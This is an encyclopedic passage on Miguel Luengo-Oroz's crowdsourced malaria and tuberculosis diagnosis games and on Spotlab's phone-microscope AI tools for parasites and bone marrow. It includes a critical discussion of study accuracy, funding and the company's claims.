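In *Plasmodium species differentiation by non-expert on-line volunteers for remote malaria field diagnosis*, Ortiz-Ruiz, Postigo and colleagues (2018) first used questionnaires to ask six people with no biomedical background to describe parasites in their own words. Later volunteers classified the parasite's life stages as "baby", "child", "teen" and "adult". By combining their answers about species and the size of the infected cell, the researchers correctly identified 70% to 90% of the images, depending on the species.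 Results were weakest for *P. malariae* and *P. knowlesi*. Volunteers mistook 40% of young *P. knowlesi* parasites for *P. falciparum*.

The team ran a much larger test with MalariaSpot Bubbles, a phone and web game released in April 2016. By July more than 25,000 people in 121 countries had played it. Each puzzle showed one infected cell, and the player chose the matching species from a set of reference pictures. The game used 114 cell images from 20 thin smears, which the team had photographed with a phone attached to a microscope. Experts had checked the species, and a DNA test had confirmed it. The team left out mixed infections and badly stained or damaged samples, and used only the young stage of each parasite.

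The results, published in 2019, cover 596,235 answers, of which 75% were correct. Players took about two seconds per answer. To combine the answers, the researchers drew random groups of 2 to 40 players and chose the species with the most votes in each group.

| Level | Species to choose from | Best accuracy of the combined vote | Players needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *P. falciparum*, *P. vivax* | 99.9% | 14 |
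| 2 | The above and *P. ovale* | 99.9% | 15 |
| 3 | The above and *P. malariae* | 99% | 25 |
| 4 | The above and *P. knowlesi* | 80% | 17 |

Individual players were far less accurate than the vote. At level 4 they recognised *P. falciparum* 81% of the time, but *P. vivax* only 61%, *P. malariae* 57% and *P. knowlesi* 45%. They mistook *P. knowlesi* for *P. malariae* in 29% of cases, an error experts also make because the two look very similar.

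Voting works well when people make different mistakes, because the wrong answers scatter and the right one still gets the most votes. But if most players see *P. malariae* in an image of *P. knowlesi*, adding more players only makes the wrong answer more certain, which is probably why accuracy at level 4 levelled off at 80%. *P. knowlesi* is the most common cause of human malaria in Malaysia, so a clinic there would have to rely on the 80% figure, while the level 3 result is more relevant in most of Africa.

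Repetition may also have helped players. Anyone who finished the game had solved at least 70 puzzles drawn from 114 pictures and had seen the right answer after each one, so some players may have learned to recognise individual pictures as well as parasites.

### From prepared images to patients

None of these studies measured how often players would diagnose a patient correctly. All 28 images in the 2012 study came from infected blood, so the study can't show how often the method would wrongly find malaria in a healthy person. Every puzzle in the species game also contained a parasite. Small error rates add up over many cells, as in the embryo nuclei example. In the largest BioGames test, the combined players wrongly called about 1% of healthy cells infected. Reading a thin smear involves examining at least 1,000 cells, so a healthy person would appear to have about ten infected ones. Mavandadi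 and colleagues expected patients to be easier to diagnose than single cells because a smear contains thousands of cells. That is reasonable for heavy infections, but for light ones the program would need a way to tell a few real parasites from about ten false ones.

TuberSpot, a sister game for tuberculosis, gives the best evidence on this because it did include images without disease. It went online on 24 March 2015, World Tuberculosis Day. In the launch announcement, Agencia SINC's *Un juego 'online' ayuda a diagnosticar la tuberculosis* (2015), UPM said that people spend over 3 billion hours a week on video games and that a small share of this time would be enough to diagnose every case of tuberculosis. García Delgado, Postigo and colleagues later tested the game with 1,790 players and 60 images of sputum, the mucus that patients cough up, in *Remote analysis of sputum smears for mycobacterium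 tuberculosis quantification using digital crowdsourcing* (2022). The best rule counted an object as a bacterium when 18 out of 29 players had marked it. This rule found 96.8% of the bacteria, and about 92% of the objects it accepted were bacteria.

Twenty of the images contained no bacteria, so the researchers added one fake to each to give players something to find. Groups of eight players, with a quorum of five, still reported additional bacteria in 6.4% of these readings. A laboratory has to read 100 fields before it calls a sputum smear negative. At that rate, about six of a healthy patient's 100 fields would look infected, and if errors were independent, the chance of no false alarm would be roughly one in 800. Errors probably cluster in a few confusing fields, which would improve the odds somewhat, but a rule that works for one image can't serve as a diagnosis without a further threshold.

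Speed is another difficulty. At 22 games per image, 100 images would take 2,200 games of up to a minute each, or up to about 37 hours of play, to save an expert 20 minutes. Images that show more blood would reduce the playing time, and many people can play at once, but they have to be online when the patient's sample arrives.

The team tried this in December 2015 at a health research centre in Manhiça, Mozambique. Staff photographed patients' samples with a phone and uploaded the images to the games, and the centre received the players' combined reading. According to García Delgado and colleagues, a case took 15 to 30 minutes after upload, with around 100 people playing. Albers (2016) says in *Gamers join real-life fight against malaria and tuberculosis* that the centre compared the results with an expert's. Neither account includes how often they agreed, so the trial shows that the connection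 worked but not how accurate the readings were. Albers liked the games but warned of a "fine line between gaming fun and potential health risk", since a wrong reading could change someone's life.

The researchers largely accepted these limits. Luengo-Oroz, Arranz and Frean wrote that they had built a tool for "parasite counting, but not malaria diagnosis". A diagnostic game would also have to detect whether any parasites were present and identify their species and stage. They wanted their tool compared with rapid tests, which are cheap but can't count parasites, and they drew no conclusion about very light infections. García Delgado and colleagues called for trials of the whole diagnostic procedure, followed by certification. They also proposed having players only sort the queue, so that experts would read the samples with the most bacteria first and still check the rest. This system would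 also need trials and certification, but it is more realistic because a player's mistake would delay a diagnosis instead of deciding it.

### Players' clicks as training data

Players' answers can also train a neural network to identify what an image shows. During training, the network predicts the label for each example and adjusts to reduce its error. This requires many labelled examples, which experts have little time to produce. Players can label them slowly because no patient is waiting for the result, and the trained network can then analyse new images without the players.

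The 2012 paper already proposed that people should first train a program and then handle only the images that were difficult for it to classify. Mavandadi and colleagues tested the second step. Their program alone found 70% of infected cells. When 27 players judged the 459 cells that the program had classified with the least confidence, about a tenth of the total, the combined system found 89%.

Lin tested the first half in a doctoral thesis at UPM, using SpotWarriors, a game about the eggs of intestinal worms. Combining 20 players' answers per image gave labels that agreed with experts' 99.1% of the time for adults and 94.6% for schoolchildren. Lin then trained the same type of network on 700 images, once with each set of labels, and measured its performance by the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the classes. The network did practically as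 well with any of the three sets, scoring 0.939 with adults' labels, 0.928 with children's and 0.932 with experts'.

The children's errors did little harm partly because Lin used a training formula that gives some weight to the network's own prediction, so a single odd label has less influence. This helps with scattered mistakes, but if most players mistook *P. knowlesi* for *P. malariae*, the network would learn to do the same, so experts would still have to check the labels for the hardest species. MalariaSpot later became part of Spotlab.

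## Spotlab, present roles and honours, 2017 to 2026

Luengo-Oroz, María Postigo Camps and María Jesús Ledesma-Carbayo founded Spotlab in 2017 to turn UPM's image-analysis research into products. The company gave that year in its summary of an EU-funded project, *Developing tools for faster, low-cost microscopy diagnosis*, on the EU's research database, CORDIS. It also counted five earlier years of research at UPM, which goes back to the launch of MalariaSpot. madri+d's *Spotlab* page, in Madrid's start-up register, gives the same founding year. The Org lists 2018, which may be when Luengo-Oroz took up his post, or a mistake.

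Postigo worked on the malaria and tuberculosis games and is now chief operating officer, according to *Maria Postigo Camps*, a page from the start-up conference South Summit. Ledesma-Carbayo is a professor of electronic engineering and has belonged since 2005 to the imaging group where Luengo-Oroz did his doctorate. Her profile at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid describes her as a co-founder and shareholder of Spotlab, and the company as a spin-off of her group's research. Several biographies call Luengo-Oroz "founder" without mentioning the two women, but "co-founder" is more accurate.

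Spotlab began with two product lines, MicroSpot for microscopes and RetiSpot for photographs of the retina. Most of the later grants and studies concern microscopes.

### Who paid for it

After a first round of investment, Spotlab won a grant from the European Innovation Council, which funds young technology companies. The grant came from phase 2 of the SME Instrument, which Postigo calls by its later name, the EIC Accelerator. Spotlab then had 14 people and a working prototype. It wanted to make an industrial product and obtain the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the EU. It told the EU that it would rather provide a million diagnoses at €1 each than one at €1 million.

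By April 2022, Spotlab and its partners in Europe, Africa and Latin America had digitised more than 3,000 samples, according to its report to the EU, *Immediate, ubiquitous and affordable image diagnosis* (CORDIS). The company had built models for counting bone marrow cells and for finding parasites in blood and stool. It said it had followed EU rules for designing medical devices but did not report obtaining the CE mark.

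In October 2022 the Gates Foundation committed $1,174,622 over 26 months (Gates Foundation, *Spotlab*, 2022) for AI diagnosis of neglected tropical diseases, infections that mostly affect poor people in hot countries.

Spotlab has also received a larger sum from Global Health EDCTP3, a partnership that funds research on infectious diseases in sub-Saharan Africa. Global Health EDCTP3's *AI detection of parasite infections* lists €1,967,500 for the company, about 39% of the budget of the MultiplexAI project. The Instituto de Salud Carlos III's *Lanzamiento del proyecto ALMA sobre inteligencia artificial y enfermedades hematológicas* (2023) reports that two public agencies in Spain put more than €1.2 million into ALMA, a project on AI for bone marrow images that Spotlab shares with hospitals and universities.

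### A phone on a microscope

Spotlab's system uses an ordinary microscope and a stained slide. A 3D-printed adapter holds a phone against the eyepiece and aligns its camera with the lens. An app photographs each field of view, and an AI model marks the cells or parasites. The app can send images to an online platform, where a remote specialist can check and correct the result. Those corrections can serve as training data.

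The adapter is much cheaper than a scanner that photographs whole slides automatically. But someone has to move the slide by hand and keep it in focus, so the result depends partly on which fields that person chooses.

For bone marrow, the app uploads the images and the model runs on a server. For parasites, Spotlab wanted a model that ran on the phone, because many clinics have no reliable internet connection. This rules out the largest models and means shrinking the images. In Spotlab's study of the Chagas disease parasite, the visible field was about 2,800 pixels across and the model took images of 640 by 640 pixels, so a parasite 100 pixels wide shrank to about 23.

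The model in that study, SSD-MobileNetV2, processes each image once and predicts boxes around likely parasites, each with a confidence score. The app shows only boxes that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more parasites but produces more false alarms. The model takes up 11 megabytes and needs about a third of a second per image on a mid-range phone.

### Detecting the Chagas parasite

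Chagas disease affects 6 to 7 million people, mostly in Latin America, and kills about 12,000 a year. During the first, acute phase, the parasite, *Trypanosoma cruzi*, circulates in the blood in large numbers, often while the patient has few symptoms. Later it persists in heart and gut muscle, and doctors have to test for antibodies instead. A microscope tool is therefore mainly useful in the acute phase, or when a weakened immune system lets the parasite multiply again.

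In *Artificial intelligence algorithm for real-time detection and counting of Trypanosoma cruzi parasites*, Lin, Solano and colleagues (May 2026) reported a test of Spotlab's phone system. Luengo-Oroz and Ledesma-Carbayo were among the 15 authors. The team used 36 smears from nine infected people at a laboratory in Cochabamba, Bolivia. Eight people had given blood and one cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain and spinal cord. The team also used a public set of 675 images of mouse blood.

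For the reference reading, annotators drew a box around every parasite in the human images, 931 in all. For the mouse images, an early version of the model proposed boxes and a person corrected them. This saves time, but it can bias the reference reading towards the model's output. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the reference box exceeded 30% of the area the two covered together.

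The table shows the phone model's results on images kept out of training. Precision is the share of its detections that were real parasites.

| Sample | Parasites to find | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human blood, thick smear | 14 | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| Human blood, thin smear | 64 | 87.5% | 91.8% |
| Human cerebrospinal fluid | 191 | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| All human samples | 269 | 87% | 86% |
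| Mouse blood, thin smear | 503 | 85.0% | 95.8% |

The overall human sensitivity of 87% is less informative than it looks because about 71% of the parasites used to calculate it came from one person's cerebrospinal fluid, and the model had trained on eight other smears from that person. The team kept each smear entirely in training or testing but did not do the same for patients, so the cerebrospinal fluid result can't show how well the model would do on someone new.

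The thick-smear result is the most worrying, even though it involves only 14 parasites, of which the model found nine. Technicians in the Brazilian Amazon sometimes find *T. cruzi* by chance while checking blood for malaria, and these checks normally begin with a thick smear. Lin and colleagues blame the shortage of training images, which is plausible, since they had only 55 labelled parasites from thick smears. Elsewhere in the paper they write that the results were above 80% for all sample types, which is wrong for thick smears.

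They also tried the system in a laboratory, where a user scanned three new thin smears while the phone marked parasites live. Two experts reviewed the saved images and agreed closely, and the senior expert's answers served as the reference. Sensitivity was 96.4% and precision 67.1%, with about seven false alarms per smear. But the app saved an image only if the model marked something or the user noticed a parasite that the model had missed. The calculation therefore left out any parasite that both missed, so the true sensitivity may be lower.

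The study does not report specificity. As with the embryo images, specificity for single objects would mean little. Specificity for patients would be very informative, but it could not be calculated because every patient in the main study had the infection. If smears from healthy people also produced about seven false alarms each, the model alone would flag nearly everyone, and a person would have to check and dismiss the alarms every time. The paper proposes using the model with this kind of human check, which could still take less work than searching the whole slide, but the study did not measure the time saved.

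MultiplexAI, which runs from June 2025 to November 2028, should provide a better test. It aims to detect several parasites with one tool, including those that cause malaria and filariasis, diseases caused by thread-like worms in the case of filariasis. Teams in Nigeria, Mozambique, Ethiopia and Côte d'Ivoire will compare the tool with established methods in laboratories and clinics, and study its cost and whether health workers accept it. One partner is the Manhiça foundation, from the Mozambican town where MalariaSpot's players read samples in 2015. In Germany, a university hospital is exploring the system for malaria and other infections that travellers bring home, according to Uniklinik Düsseldorf's *AI-supported Point-of-Care Microscopy*.

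### Counting bone marrow cells

Spotlab's most commercial product is for blood disease. Blood cells develop in the bone marrow, so doctors who suspect leukaemia or a similar illness draw out a little marrow, spread it on glass and stain it. In bone marrow cytology, a haematologist identifies the cells under a microscope and works out the proportion of each type. A large share of blasts (immature cells) suggests acute leukaemia, while a large share of plasma cells (which make antibodies) suggests multiple myeloma.

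The haematologist usually counts 500 cells, a slow job on which experts often disagree. Some of the disagreement is pure chance. If a proportion p of the cells belong to one type, a count of n cells has a margin of error of roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 10% of the cells in a patient's marrow are plasma cells, the usual threshold for diagnosing myeloma, a perfect observer who counts 500 cells could easily get anything from 7.4% to 12.6%. Counting 2,000 cells halves the margin, to 1.3 percentage points either way. A program has an advantage here because it can count thousands of cells with little extra work. But counting more cells, like adding more MalariaSpot players, doesn't correct systematic mistakes, such as regularly taking plasma cells for lymphocytes.

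*Digital Microscopy Augmented by Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Bone Marrow Samples* (Bermejo-Peláez, Rueda Charro and colleagues, 2024) describes Spotlab's system. Luengo-Oroz was the last author, and his former thesis supervisor, Andrés Santos, was a co-author. The user photographs at least 20 fields, pressing a foot pedal for each picture so that both hands stay on the microscope. One network finds every cell with a nucleus, and another sorts the cells into six groups, including blasts and plasma cells, with a seventh for cells too damaged to classify. The haematologist then corrects any labels that look wrong, and the program calculates the proportions.

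The training images came from 101 samples at Madrid's Hospital 12 de Octubre. Three haematologists labelled 61,344 cells, and the team dropped the 4,171 on which the haematologists disagreed. Dropping them gave the network cleaner examples but also removed many of the cells for which a doctor would most want help. About half of the remaining cells were in the "damaged" group, and only 1,105 were plasma cells.

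The researchers evaluated the whole system on 16 later samples from the same hospital. They chose a range of diseases but excluded badly stained samples and those with a certain level of dysplasia, meaning abnormally shaped cells. Dysplasia is a defining sign of myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of marrow disorders, so the study provides little evidence about how the system performs on them. Bermejo-Peláez and colleagues concluded that the system speeds up counting and reduces disagreement between observers. Sixteen samples from one hospital are a reasonable start, but they can't show how the system would perform elsewhere.

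### MedulAI in 14 hospitals

MedulAI is both Spotlab's marrow product and a project to introduce it in Spanish hospitals. Spotlab's partners in the project are the Spanish Society of Haematology and Haemotherapy and the drug company GSK, which supports it through the Gate2Health innovation programme. The three presented the project at a signing ceremony, which Europa Press covered on 26 June in *La SEHH, SpotLab y GSK presentan MedulAI* (2026).

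The 14 participating centres are in seven regions and range from large Madrid hospitals such as La Paz and Ramón y Cajal to Nuestra Señora de Sonsoles in the small city of Ávila. Hospital 12 de Octubre is not among them, so the project could show how well the system works on slides prepared by other laboratories. Leonor Arenillas, a haematologist on the society's board, said that it could also help hospitals with few specialists get second opinions.

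The partners claim that the tool cuts the time for analysing cells by up to 80% and standardises diagnosis by up to 62.5%. Both figures are maximums, so a hospital would need to know the typical results, as well as which steps the time includes. For example, if a manual count takes 20 minutes and checking the AI's answers takes four, the saving is 80%. If photographing the slide takes another five minutes, the saving falls to 55%.

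The standardisation figure is harder to interpret because the partners didn't explain how they measured it. It presumably refers to differences between observers. Those differences can shrink because doctors who all start from the same AI suggestions may accept the same mistakes. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare the results with a reference reading by experts who had not seen the suggestions.

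Parc Taulí (2026), one of the participating hospitals, repeated both claims and described the system as clinically validated. It cited more than 1,000 patients, validation at several hospitals and 17 journal and conference publications. That is far more evidence than the 2024 evaluation provided, but the hospital did not identify the study behind either percentage. Some of the team's conference work concerns a different question. The poster *Leveraging AI for Predicting Genetic Alterations in Multiple Myeloma through Morphological Analysis* (Bermejo-Peláez, Mendoza-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) was about predicting genetic changes in myeloma from the appearance of marrow cells.

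Similar questions apply to other companies' products. Zini, Marra and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the Performance of Siemens Scopio Digital Morphology on Bone Marrow*, tested a rival system on 350 samples during routine hospital work and noted that data from such use remain limited. A study of that size across the 14 MedulAI centres would give Spotlab's claims a much stronger basis.

Parc Taulí stated that the specialist remains responsible for interpreting every sample. At the launch, Luengo-Oroz told Europa Press that Spotlab wanted to extend what specialists could do, not replace them. The partners did not mention royalties for the doctors whose labels trained the program, although Luengo-Oroz had proposed such payments in 2019 as part of his solidarity principle.

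### Present posts and recent statements

Luengo-Oroz was still Spotlab's chief executive in June 2026. He is also a professor at UPM's doctoral school, according to two pages titled *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*, one from the Obama Foundation and a 2025 one from the Infoshare technology conference. Both pages probably rely on information from him. The marrow and Chagas papers list him only under Spotlab, while Ledesma-Carbayo appears under UPM, so his university post is probably secondary.

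His recent statements are more about what AI could do for medicine than how governments should control it. On 27 May 2025 he gave a talk at Infoshare called "AI for Humanity Grand Challenges". That September, ISGlobal (2025), the Barcelona health institute that coordinates MultiplexAI, announced the project. Luengo-Oroz said he wanted to turn the world's microscopes into "a network of intelligent devices", according to Biotech Spain's *The MultiplexAI project aims to transform parasitic disease diagnosis with AI*. The article also included a promise of "expert-level results in real time". This is still a goal, because the African trials are not due to finish until 2028 and the Chagas model missed five of 14 parasites in thick smears.

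The Infoshare note describes Spotlab as "a frontier AI lab" that works on drug-industry research as well as diagnosis. "Frontier" usually refers to developers of the largest general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but Spotlab's published work uses small models that perform narrow tasks and can run on cheap equipment.

### Honours

The Obama Foundation lists Luengo-Oroz among its Leaders in Europe, a programme for people whose work serves the public. The agency Speakers Associates dates this award to 2023 in its biography, *Miguel Luengo-Oroz*. Ashoka confirms his fellowship, which Speakers Associates and Infoshare both list without a year.

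They also list two other awards without years. The first is from MIT Technology Review. The agency calls it "TR35", the magazine's list of innovators under 35, while Infoshare calls it "social innovator of the year". These may be the same award, because the magazine has also run national lists with special categories. The second is an EU award for responsible research and innovation, but neither biography names the awarding body or the winning project.

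Luengo-Oroz's fellowship of the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, appears only in the agency's biography, again without a year. It is closer to a membership than a prize, since people can apply for it and pay an annual subscription.
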